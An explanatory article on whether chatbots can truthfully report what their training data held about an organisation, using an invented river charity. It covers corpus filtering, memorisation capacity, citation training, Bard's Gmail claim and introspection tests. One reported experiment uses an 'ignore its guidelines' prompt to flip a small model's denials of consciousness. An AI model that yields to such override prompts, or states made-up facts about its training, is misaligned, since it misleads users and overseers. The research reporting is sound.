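# Can a language model report what its training data said about an organisation?

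## What does it mean to ask a model about its training data?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up companies, charities, universities and public agencies. Some users also ask what the model's training data contained about an organisation, such as whether it included the organisation's website, how much press coverage it held and which reports were in it. The model usually replies in fluent prose.

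A chatbot cannot look things up in its training corpus, the collection of text on which its developer trained the model. The developer keeps the corpus and in most cases has not published it. The model generates a reply about its corpus in the same way as any other text, and the reply can be wrong. In 2023, for example, Google's chatbot Bard wrote that its training data included Gmail, which Google denied.

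An invented charity, the Tarn Valley Water Trust, can illustrate how information about an organisation passes from the web into a model and then into its answers. The trust looks after a small river and employs three people. Its online presence consists of a six-page website, two local newspaper stories and an entry in the charity regulator's public register. Those nine pages come to perhaps 6,000 tokens, the words or pieces of words in which a model processes and produces text.

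### How a web page gets into a corpus, or fails to

Much of the web text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation founded in 2007 that keeps an open archive of more than 300 billion pages. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* describes a two-week crawl that gathered 2.20 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, including about 768 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The trust's presence therefore depends on whether the crawler reached its pages, even before any AI developer chooses what to include.

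Developers process the raw archive before training on it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this processing in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the training data of its Olmo 3 models along with the models. The team started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots running to the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. It first applied simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, documents with many symbols or few letters, repetitive pages, and pages in which a language classifier found no English. This cut the total by 84.6 per cent, to 38.8 billion.

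The team then removed duplicates in three passes. The first removed exact copies, which made up 67 per cent of the remaining documents, and left 12.8 billion. The second looked for near copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and kept only the version with the latest crawl date. The third cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across the collection, but kept at least one occurrence of each. This left 9.7 billion documents in the web pool.

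Even a page in the pool was not certain to be used in training. The team sorted the pool into 24 topics, graded the documents within each topic by a classifier's quality score, and set how often each grade should appear. In one of their examples, the lowest 40 per cent is dropped and the top 5 per cent appears seven times. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, roughly a third of the pool, which supplied 4.51 trillion of its 5.93 trillion tokens. Some corpora are larger. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered and deduplicated Common Crawl in a similar way and trained on 20.7 trillion tokens in all. If all the trust's pages had entered the Olmo 3 mix once, they would have made up about one token in a billion.

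Filters remove some kinds of page more often than others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page, classed 7.7 million of them as belonging to organisations, and ran ten common filters on a random page from each site. The rules DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals'. The researchers had expected organisations to do better, since they can pay for editing, but organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and to use fewer of the common words, such as "the", "of" and "with", that the Gopher rules check for. The gap is modest, and the study tested each filter alone, whereas developers combine several. The results for classifiers that favour pages with links from Reddit or Wikipedia may matter more to a small charity. These classifiers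 gave news sites high scores, so a corpus could easily keep a newspaper's account of an organisation but drop the organisation's own pages.

The first step might remove the Tarn Valley Water Trust's contact page because it is too short. The regulator's entry shares most of its wording with thousands of others, so the last deduplication pass might strip it down to a name and some figures. One of the news stories also ran later on a sister paper's site, and only that copy might survive. The story would then be in the corpus under an address that nobody at the trust would think to check.

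### From the corpus to an assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, a guide for general readers, describe the task as automated prediction of the next word, an idea decades older than chatbots. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text from the corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then compares this with the token that does come next. The penalty, which engineers call the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training tries to make this sum small:

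−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Suppose a news story reads "The Tarn Valley Water Trust began work in 2009", and "2009" is a single token. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.01, the loss there is 4.6 (in natural logarithms), compared with 0.7 at a probability of 0.5. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make "2009" slightly more probable after those words.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are all that the model keeps of its corpus. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 tokens per weight. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the next token. Training does not record provenance, meaning which document a piece of information came from, unless the text names its source.

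Differing cutoff dates and synthetic text complicate what "in the training data" can mean. A model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing, but parts of a corpus can end at different times. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, the web pages run to December 2024, while the copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. After pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues also trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected text, including synthetic questions and answers derived from Reddit and Wikipedia. A document's content can therefore reach a model in words that the document never used.

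Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Olmo 3's post-training used sample replies, then pairs of better and worse replies, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, for instance those that a program can check. Post-training shapes the model's tone, refusals, self-descriptions and abstentions, which are replies that it does not know the answer.

Two more kinds of text reach the model only when someone uses the assistant. The system prompt is text that the company running the chatbot places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Retrieval fetches documents, for example by web search, and adds them to the model's input while it answers.

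### Four sources of an answer

When someone asks an assistant what it knows about the Tarn Valley Water Trust, it can draw on its weights, instructions from post-training, the system prompt, or pages it fetches during the conversation.

Pretraining may have made the right facts about the trust probable under the model's weights, if the corpus repeated them enough. But the weights also carry general patterns about small river charities, and the model can infer a good deal from the trust's name alone. "The trust works with landowners and volunteers to improve water quality" is a safe guess about almost any such charity, so the model could write it and be right without drawing on any document about this one. If the model then adds a founder's name or a budget, that detail is a hallucination if it is false or has no support.

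Post-training changes the same weights, so these two sources differ in content but not in where they are stored. Post-training adds habits about how to reply. A model that describes its training data as publicly available web text plus licensed and synthetic material may be repeating wording it learned as an assistant. Developers publish such descriptions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A reply that matches this list is accurate, but the model can produce it without being able to inspect the corpus.

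The system prompt can give a model facts directly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage about Anthropic from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. In June 2026 the company suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The passage gives these dates and adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice", because the events happened after its training data ended. Claude can therefore answer a user's question about the suspension correctly even though its training data didn't cover it.

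Even a model's statements about its training can come from its system prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean documentation page that carries the English text of the prompt, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as the end of June 2026. The prompt also instructs the model, when it has no real basis for a name or figure, to say that it does not know. So when the model states its cutoff, or declines to guess who chairs the trust, the response may come from the prompt.

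Reading the published prompts does not settle which source an answer came from. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version per current model, for some chats with web search turned off, and keeps other versions unpublished. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt does not mention, and received detailed rules for its use. The model attributed the rules to extra instructions that depend on the features in use. That explanation is only the model's output, though it fits Anthropic's statement. A reader who had seen only the published prompt might have attributed the rules to training.

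Retrieval causes the most confusion for organisations because it works so well. An assistant with web search looks up the trust's name, finds its website and the regulator's entry, and writes a summary with the latest income figure and working links. It could produce the same summary if its training data had contained nothing about the trust. The links show that the answer came from the current web. A model with a June cutoff can therefore give a good description of a charity that registered in October.

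Turning search off removes the fetched pages and leaves the other three sources in place. With search on, the model still uses its weights, so a sentence with no link may come from a fetched page or from training, and the reader cannot tell which.

### Five questions that sound like one

Asking a model about its training data can mean at least five different questions, and answering each requires different evidence. In conversation, people tend not to distinguish "What does the model know about us?" from "What was in its training data about us?"

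| Question | What would answer it for the trust |
|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | The trust's accounts, its staff, the regulator's register |
| Does the model know it? | Tests of the model without search or hints in the prompt |
| Did the corpus contain it? | A search of the corpus itself |
| How much did the corpus contain? | A count of documents, tokens and repetitions |
| Which documents were they? | Records of addresses and crawl dates |

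Whether a model's answer is correct is a separate question from whether the model learned it from its training data. Suppose the model gives 2009 as the year the trust began, and the register gives the same year. The model may have learned the date, or it may have guessed a likely year for a charity of that kind. If one of the newspapers misprinted the year as 2007 and that story stayed in the corpus, a model that gives 2007 every time has learned a false date from its corpus.

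A model's failure to answer is no easier to interpret. The correct story may have appeared once in the corpus, among trillions of tokens, and the model may still be unable to answer. The model may also correctly describe what the trust does even though the filters removed every page of the trust's website, because a funder's annual report listed its grants. A charity that concludes from a correct answer that "they used our website" has skipped from the first row of the table to the last.

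### What a truthful report would have to include

If a developer with full access to its files wrote to the Tarn Valley Water Trust about one model's training data, it would have to name the corpus and the stages of training that the letter covers, since a page absent from pretraining can appear in a later stage. It would also give the date range of the crawls and say whether it searched only for the trust's full name or also for "TVWT", misspellings, and passages that describe the trust's work without naming it.

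The letter would then give the findings, which are invented, like the charity. Crawlers had captured eight of the nine pages. Three pages of the website entered training, in versions from March 2024, and the model saw each of them once. One news story entered in the sister paper's copy, and the model saw it twice. The filters removed the other story, the contact page and a page of photographs. The regulator's entry survived as 40 tokens. The letter would state what each surviving text contained, including the wrong year, because the trust could not learn from a list of addresses what the corpus contained about it. It would also distinguish the page that no crawler captured from those that the developer removed, because "not found" could mean either.

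Public descriptions of training data are much less detailed than this. In a training-data summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) describes the material its crawlers may encounter as including "most forms of publicly available online data". A reader can't tell from that description whether the data covers a particular river charity.

An outsider without the files could at best give the trust a statistical estimate of whether a given page was in the corpus. That estimate should be reported with the test's false-positive rate, which is the share of texts not used in training that the test flags as used. If a test has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and the developer used none of a thousand charities' home pages, the test will still flag about fifty of them.

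## What is left of a document after training?

Suppose the Tarn Valley Water Trust's "about" page passes the filters and enters a model's training corpus. The page is 400 tokens long and includes the sentence "Miriam Holt set up the trust in 2009." The model will process the page once, or a few times if the developer repeats high-scoring text. What it retains depends on how a single training step works and how millions of later steps change the result.

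### One page among millions of updates

The training software puts the page into a batch with thousands of other texts and computes the loss at each token. The loss is low when a word is easy to predict, like "trust" after "Miriam Holt set up the", and high when it is hard to predict, like "Holt" after "Miriam". Facts particular to one organisation tend to be in tokens with a high loss, because they can't be predicted from general English.

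The software then works out, for each weight, how a slight increase would change the average loss over the batch. This figure is the weight's gradient. In the simplest version of the method, every weight then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that limits how far one batch can change the model's weights. If a batch holds 4 million tokens, the trust's 400 tokens are one ten-thousandth of it, and the update averages their effect with that of every recipe, court judgment and football report in the same batch. After the update, the model is probably a little more likely to predict "Holt" after "Miriam" in text about the trust. The software discards the gradient, and the weights contain no separate entry for the page.

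Training on 15 trillion tokens in batches of that size takes 3.75 million updates. Each update after the trust's page shifts the same weights to suit other texts, few of which relate to the trust. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Chang and colleagues inserted invented facts into a model's training text at intervals. The model learned a little of each fact at every exposure, and the gain then decayed. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes the process as many "micro-updates" that fade unless the fact comes up again.

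*LMEnt* (2025) tracked the facts that models learned and forgot during training, and found no correlation between the learning-rate schedule and the acquisition of knowledge. The higher learning rate early in training may therefore not make a model learn more from the pages it sees then.

### The loss ignores the source

The developer's files store the address and crawl date of the trust's page beside its text, but the training loss is calculated only on the text. Two models that predict the page equally well therefore get the same loss, even if only one could name the website it came from, so training does not favour the one that kept the source. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, give this neglect of attribution as the reason models cite so unreliably.

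A label that marks a text's source can help a model learn what follows. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies mixed with useless text, with seven useless tokens for every useful one. The useless text cut the models' capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20. When they put a special token at the start of every useful passage, which they compare to printing "wikipedia.org" above each Wikipedia paragraph, the loss shrank to a factor of two. The models had learned to treat the token as a sign of text worth storing. This doesn't show that they could cite a source, since a model can use such a label to sort its input without linking any particular fact to it.

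### The capacity arithmetic

A large model can store its whole corpus, including the sources, only if it has enough capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity by training models on text with no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each string 704. A model that had memorised a string could encode it in fewer bits, and the researchers used the number of bits saved to measure how much the model had memorised. Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (weights) memorised small collections completely. As the collections grew, the total that a model memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

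Applied to a model with 70 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the estimate gives:

70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes

252 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.017 bits per token

The model's estimated capacity is one bit for every 60 tokens of training data. At four bytes of plain text per token, the corpus would fill about 60 terabytes, some 1,900 times that capacity. If the capacity were divided equally among tokens, the trust's nine pages, which total 6,000 tokens, would get about 100 bits. Storing a founding year from the past century takes 6.6 bits, and storing a full name from a pool of 160 million takes 27. With perfect coding, the trust's share would hold the names of its three employees and two such years.

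The calculation rests on several assumptions. It applies a ceiling measured on small models to one at least 3,500 times larger, and it gives all the capacity to memorised detail and none to grammar, reasoning or general knowledge. The models in the experiments were often trained on the same string hundreds of times, whereas a web page may appear once. Other factors could make the estimate too low. Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, because training does not always find the best weights, and ordinary prose takes fewer bits to store than random strings do. The equal share is the least realistic assumption, because a model may hold a famous speech word for word and nothing from a parish newsletter.

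Other measurements give lower ceilings. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts that a model could use to answer questions. They found 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a test like Morris and colleagues', with random labels, on another family of small models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

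| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 70 billion parameters | Equal share for the trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 252 billion bits | 101 bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 140 billion bits | 56 bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 70 billion bits | 28 bits |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.8 | 55 billion bits | 22 bits |

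On any of these figures, the model cannot contain a copy of its corpus, but it can contain a great many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that all of English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could store after enough exposures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes. If a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't know when a small charity began, lack of space is unlikely to be the reason, because the date takes only a few bits. It is more likely that the date appeared too few times during training.

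### Repetition

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared the accuracy of models' answers with the number of relevant documents in their training corpora. For a question such as where Dante was born, the researchers counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when its corpus held around ten such documents per question, and more than 55 per cent when it held 10,000. In a sample the researchers read, only a third of these documents contained enough to answer the question, so a count of ten may mean that about three documents state the fact.

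Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had had few, because the first model had already done badly on them. This result makes a causal link between relevant documents and accuracy much more plausible than the correlation alone would.

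Kandpal and colleagues also extended their trend line and concluded that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare facts. That projection is based on one family of models from 2022, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but later work has also found that accuracy depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a small model trained on a fully public corpus and found that, without retrieval, its accuracy was more than twice as high for answers supported by more than 50 documents as for answers supported by one to five.

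Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put model size and frequency into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50, and scored how closely the references matched real works. For models with P parameters and topics with S publications, the scores followed

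quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 publications to 100 adds as much inside the brackets as going from 100,000 to a million. The formula accounted for 60 per cent of the variation across 16 models. S is a count from a catalogue of scholarly works, used as a stand-in for the unknown number of training documents, so some of the remaining variation may come from that substitution. If the pattern carries over to organisations, it favours large companies over small charities.

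### Varied wording

Some documents are more useful than others, and document counts don't reflect this. In an earlier part of their series *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote one six-sentence biography for each, always with the facts in the same order. They trained a model on the biographies until it could reproduce them almost perfectly. They then taught it to answer questions about half the people and tested it on the other half. It answered 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, differing in wording and order, the figure was 96.6 per cent.

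The researchers looked inside the models to find out why. A model trained on one biography of each person could predict the person's employer only after reading the sentences that came before it, because the model had learned the paragraph as a sequence. A model trained on five varied biographies of each person could predict all six facts from the name alone.

A model could in the same way complete the trust's sentence "Miriam Holt set up the trust in" and still fail when someone asks when the Tarn Valley Water Trust began. A funder's report that gives the date in different words would probably help more than a story that two newspapers print word for word. The experiment overstates the problem for models trained on the open web, though. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on several biographies of some people and only one of each of the others, its answers about the others also improved.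 A commercial model has processed many varied accounts of charities, which may help it to answer questions about this one from a single account.

Later work suggests that rephrasing documents helps less than earlier experiments indicated. Lee and colleagues took 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were newer than their models' training data, and compared ways of presenting them using the same number of tokens. Under conditions close to ordinary pretraining, a model with 7 billion parameters initially answered 34.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the documents' facts correctly. Its score rose to 37.2 per cent with repeated copies of the originals, 37.5 with paraphrases added, and 42.3 when blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages about the documents replaced the originals, although this last model was worse at recalling the originals'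 exact phrases. They found that paraphrasing helped mainly when batches were small, which may explain why its effect had looked so large in earlier experiments.

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, trained several small models further on invented facts and found that the models learned new facts about familiar subjects more readily than facts about new ones. A model should therefore learn about a new grant from a famous foundation more readily than the name of the obscure charity that received it.

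### A fact and its inverse

Frequency can also lead a model to recognise a fact stated one way but not the other. For example, a model may confirm that Ann is married to Ben but deny that Ben is married to Ann. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OLMo2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers counted how often people and places appear in Dolma, an 11-terabyte training corpus released with the OLMo models, and chose Wikidata facts linking two names that differed widely in frequency. They asked the model yes-or-no questions, trying up to 36 combinations of alternative names for each fact, and counted a fact as recognised if the model answered "yes" at least once.

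For 1,005 married couples, one partner's name appeared more than 100,000 times in the corpus and the other's fewer than 1,000 times. The model recognised 70.9 per cent of these marriages when the question began with the famous partner and 45.0 per cent when it began with the obscure one. The gap was smaller for siblings, at 78.6 against 67.5 per cent, and places that border each other showed no significant difference at this level of frequency. For couples whose names were both common, the rates were nearly equal, at 66.6 per cent in one direction and 67.3 per cent in the other. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose corpora are not public, showed a similar pattern.

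He and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way people write. Well-known names tend to come first in a sentence, as its subject, and a model learns to predict later words from earlier ones. Their scores cover only true statements, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would raise them. A model might also answer "yes" more readily to any sentence that opens with a famous name, and the scores alone cannot rule that out.

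The test did not include organisations, but a cautious questioner would still ask about a partnership in both directions. A model might confirm that a national rivers charity is a partner of the Tarn Valley Water Trust but deny that the trust is a partner of the charity, so a single "no" is weak evidence that the training data did not mention the partnership.

### Training a model to keep its sources

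Researchers have tried to train models to identify the sources of their answers. Khalifa and colleagues generated 100,000 short documents of invented facts about people and inserted an identifier into the text of each one. They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents. Then they used questions about half of the documents to teach the model to follow each answer with the identifier of its source document, and tested it on the other half.

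The model could rarely cite the right source for a single fact when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and its first choice of source was right for 47.3 per cent of those correct answers. That share fell to 39.8 per cent with random eight-digit identifiers. Repeating the identifier increased the number of training tokens by about 80 per cent, and it worked only when the training data also included reshuffled copies of each document.

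In their experiments each fact appeared in exactly one document, which is not the case on the web. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used real text from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and scientific papers, along with invented documents that no model had been trained on before, and identified each document by its title. When the title was merely added at the end of each passage, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the right source in 2.4 per cent of its citations for questions about scientific papers.

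Repeating the invented documents in training did not help the model name the sources of its own answers, and its success rate fell from 7.8 to 6.0 per cent. Its success at naming a document when given the full text rose from 27.0 to 74.6 per cent. The model had learned which title follows which text, but could not apply that to a fact stated in other words.

Huang and colleagues then generated questions and answers that restated the facts in many forms and in both directions, from source to fact and from fact to source. Correct citations rose to 32.6 per cent for the scientific papers and 24.4 per cent for the invented documents. This added about seven times as many tokens as the original 390 million. The scores may be slightly too low, since the test accepted only one document per question even if another also supported the answer.

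Developers of ordinary models do not normally attach an identifier to every document and train the model repeatedly on it. Doing so at the same ratio for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would require generating more than 100 trillion tokens. Both teams also restricted the model to identifiers that existed in the corpus. This prevented it from inventing a source, though it could still choose the wrong one. An ordinary chatbot has no such restriction. Even a model trained in this way cites a title because it has learned to associate that title with a fact. If five documents state the fact, the citation does not show which of them the model learned it from.

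Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI without this training. It scored 93 per cent for accuracy on the questions about scientific papers, but none of its citations were right. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, 23 per cent of its citations were right. Wikipedia's titles are easier to produce, partly because models memorise many of them and partly because the title is often the name of the subject. An organisation's web address can be just as easy to guess. A model that had never processed the Tarn Valley Water Trust's website could guess the address from the trust's name, offer it as a source, and happen to be right.

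## Can a model look back at its own training?

Within a day of Google opening its chatbot Bard to its first users on 21 March 2023, the AI researcher Kate Crawford asked Bard where its dataset came from. The reply listed public datasets "such as Wikipedia, GitHub, and Stack Overflow", data from partner companies, and Google's internal data, including "data from Google Search, Gmail, and other products". According to Information Age (2023), Crawford posted the exchange on Twitter and assumed that Bard was wrong, since otherwise Google was "crossing some serious legal boundaries".

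Google's Workspace account replied that Bard "is not trained on Gmail data". A second reply, which misspelled Bard's name, promised that no private data would be used to train it. Google later deleted that reply. The Register's *Google says it did not train its AI chatbot Bard on your private emails* (2023) quotes a longer statement in which Google called Bard's answer an example of a model confidently presenting inaccurate information. Google also said it did not use personal data from Gmail "to improve Bard".

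Google had also published the make-up of the corpus behind LaMDA, the model on which it built Bard. *Don’t trust AI to talk accurately about itself* (Willison, 2023) quotes the figures. Half of the corpus's 1.56 trillion words came from dialogue on public forums. English Wikipedia, code-related sites and C4, a dataset drawn from Common Crawl, supplied 12.5 per cent each, and other web pages in English and other languages made up the rest. The list doesn't include email, but it describes LaMDA as Google documented it in 2022, and Google may have added other data before it released Bard.

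Some critics remained doubtful. MacKinnon (2023) pointed out that Google had trained Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that finishes users' sentences, on users' emails, and had not said whether Bard was trained on any of the same data. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google had dismissed, claimed that the model behind Bard also powered autocomplete. *Why won't Google give a straight answer on whether Bard was trained on Gmail data?*, an article reposted by beSpacific, drew attention to the word "improve", which could leave room for earlier training on emails. It also wrongly claimed that Google had never denied training Bard on Gmail, when the Workspace account had explicitly denied it. The point about Smart Compose is a fair reason to want more disclosure, but it is weak evidence about Bard.

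### Why Bard's answer was not evidence

Bard's statement should not have moved anyone's opinion in either direction. A statement is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(statement | Gmail used) ÷ P(statement | Gmail not used)

Suppose a reader thought there was a 5 per cent chance that Google had used Gmail, and Bard would have named Gmail in 30 per cent of its replies whether or not Google had. The fraction is then 1, and the reader should still put the chance at 5 per cent.

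The two probabilities were probably close, because Bard could have produced the answer even if its training data contained no emails. Willison argues that once a reply contains the words "Google's internal data", Search and Gmail are likely to come next. Training on emails would have taught the model how people write emails, but ordinary emails don't contain statements that Google will use them to train a chatbot.

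Bard was right about Wikipedia, which is on the published list. That doesn't make the Gmail claim more credible, since Wikipedia is a safe guess for almost any large language model. Google had an interest in denying the claim, but its denial was still better evidence than Bard's answer, because its staff could check the company's records and a false denial would have carried legal risk.

### Where a self-description comes from

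A developer assembles a corpus before training a model on it, so the corpus can't normally describe the finished model, but it can contain a great deal about earlier ones. In 2023, as Willison noted, ChatGPT could answer detailed questions about GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, because people had been writing about GPT-3 for years. Training data drawn from today's web may similarly include the published account of Olmo 3's corpus. A model trained on that account could give Olmo 3's figures as its own when someone asks about its training data.

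Post-training is a more direct source. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" appears in the published training data of two families of small open models. It did not occur in the Pile, a corpus of 383 billion tokens from before chatbots were common. In Dolma, a later corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, it occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens, or about 730 times. In the sample dialogues that the Allen Institute for AI used to turn its OLMo 2 model into an assistant, it occurred between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion tokens, or about 1,700 times in only 0.65 billion tokens. The developer chose those dialogues, so a model that describes itself in such terms is largely repeating the developer's examples.

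The resulting self-description can be shallow. Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 assistant, which has about a billion weights, whether it was conscious, and it denied this in 23 of 25 replies. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day, with riverside walks and birdsong, in 24 of 25. Larger assistants have had far more post-training and may be steadier, but their statements would still not be evidence if the steadiness came from training. Šekrst applies this to denials of consciousness as well as claims of it, and it also applies to statements about training data. If Bard had told Crawford that its corpus contained no emails, that answer would have been no better as evidence than the one it gave.

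The system prompt can supply a developer's name or a cutoff date, as it does for Claude Fable 5.1. The model can infer the rest. TechRadar's *Don't worry, Google's Bard isn't trained using your private Gmails* suggested that Bard had combined what it knew about other AI systems with the kinds of data that Google could access. This is only a journalist's guess, but it requires only ordinary text prediction. If the Tarn Valley Water Trust asked a model whether its training data included the trust's website, the model could reason that large corpora contain many charities' websites and answer "probably", which would be a sensible estimate about charities in general.

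### Wrong developers and wrong dates

Models have misidentified their own developer, which is about the simplest fact about their training. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a case where a user asked Google's Bard in Chinese whether Baidu, a Chinese search company, had developed it. Bard said yes, then said no when asked whether Google had. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to accept in one exchange that OpenAI had made it. In *STEMMA* (2026), researchers could still get models to misidentify themselves by using adversarial prompts, and the models that named another developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. People write most about these companies' chatbots, so their names are likely completions of "I was developed by".

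Training cutoff dates are easier to check. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably in advance, such as the date of an actor's death. They scored each model's answers from 0 to 2, ordered the scores by event date, and used a statistical method to find where the average dropped. They also asked each model for its cutoff.

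| Model | Model's own claim | Developer's date | Where scores dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | late 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

GPT-4o gave a cutoff date that matched both its developer's date and the test result. The date gpt-oss-120b gave, September 2021, was almost three years off its developer's date and two years off the test result. Early versions of ChatGPT used models with a September 2021 cutoff, and many chatbot replies on the web mention that date. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave September 2021 as one of two dates, although Google gives June 2024. Copying from text about older models would explain both errors, but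 Pęzik and colleagues suggest other causes for gpt-oss-120b, such as post-training that makes the model's claims about its knowledge more cautious.

One weakness of the test is that a model may refuse to answer questions about recent events because post-training taught it to, even if its corpus covered them. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47 per cent of the questions about events between its two drops and 95 per cent of those about events after the second. Still, the scores are based on what the model could answer about dated events, which is much closer to the training data than a date the model gives for itself.

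### Can a model inspect itself?

These errors show that models often describe themselves without any inspection, but inspection may still be possible. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether models have some form of introspection. Most of this work concerns activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. Activations change with every token, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

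A model can describe itself accurately without introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training. Lindsey counts an accurate report as introspective only if it also depends on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. The dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state from its own earlier replies does not qualify. The model must also register something about the state before putting it into words, though Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models do this.

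To test for dependence, Lindsey changed the state directly in several of Anthropic's Claude models. The first step was to find a pattern of activations for a concept such as dust:

dust vector = activations for "Tell me about dust" − average activations for the same request with other words

Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its network, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injected thought, identified the concept, noticed the injection before mentioning the word, and stayed coherent.

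Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the most favourable strength and about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. Lindsey also added the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and this did not make the model more likely to say "yes". The result is therefore hard to explain by random guessing or a general tendency to agree.

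The ability is also fragile. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model replied that there was no injected thought, then remarked that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injection. Lindsey warns that even in successful trials, the model may have invented its descriptions of how the thought felt. Newer models may do better, since the two models that performed best in the test were also the most capable.

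### Two conditions for introspection

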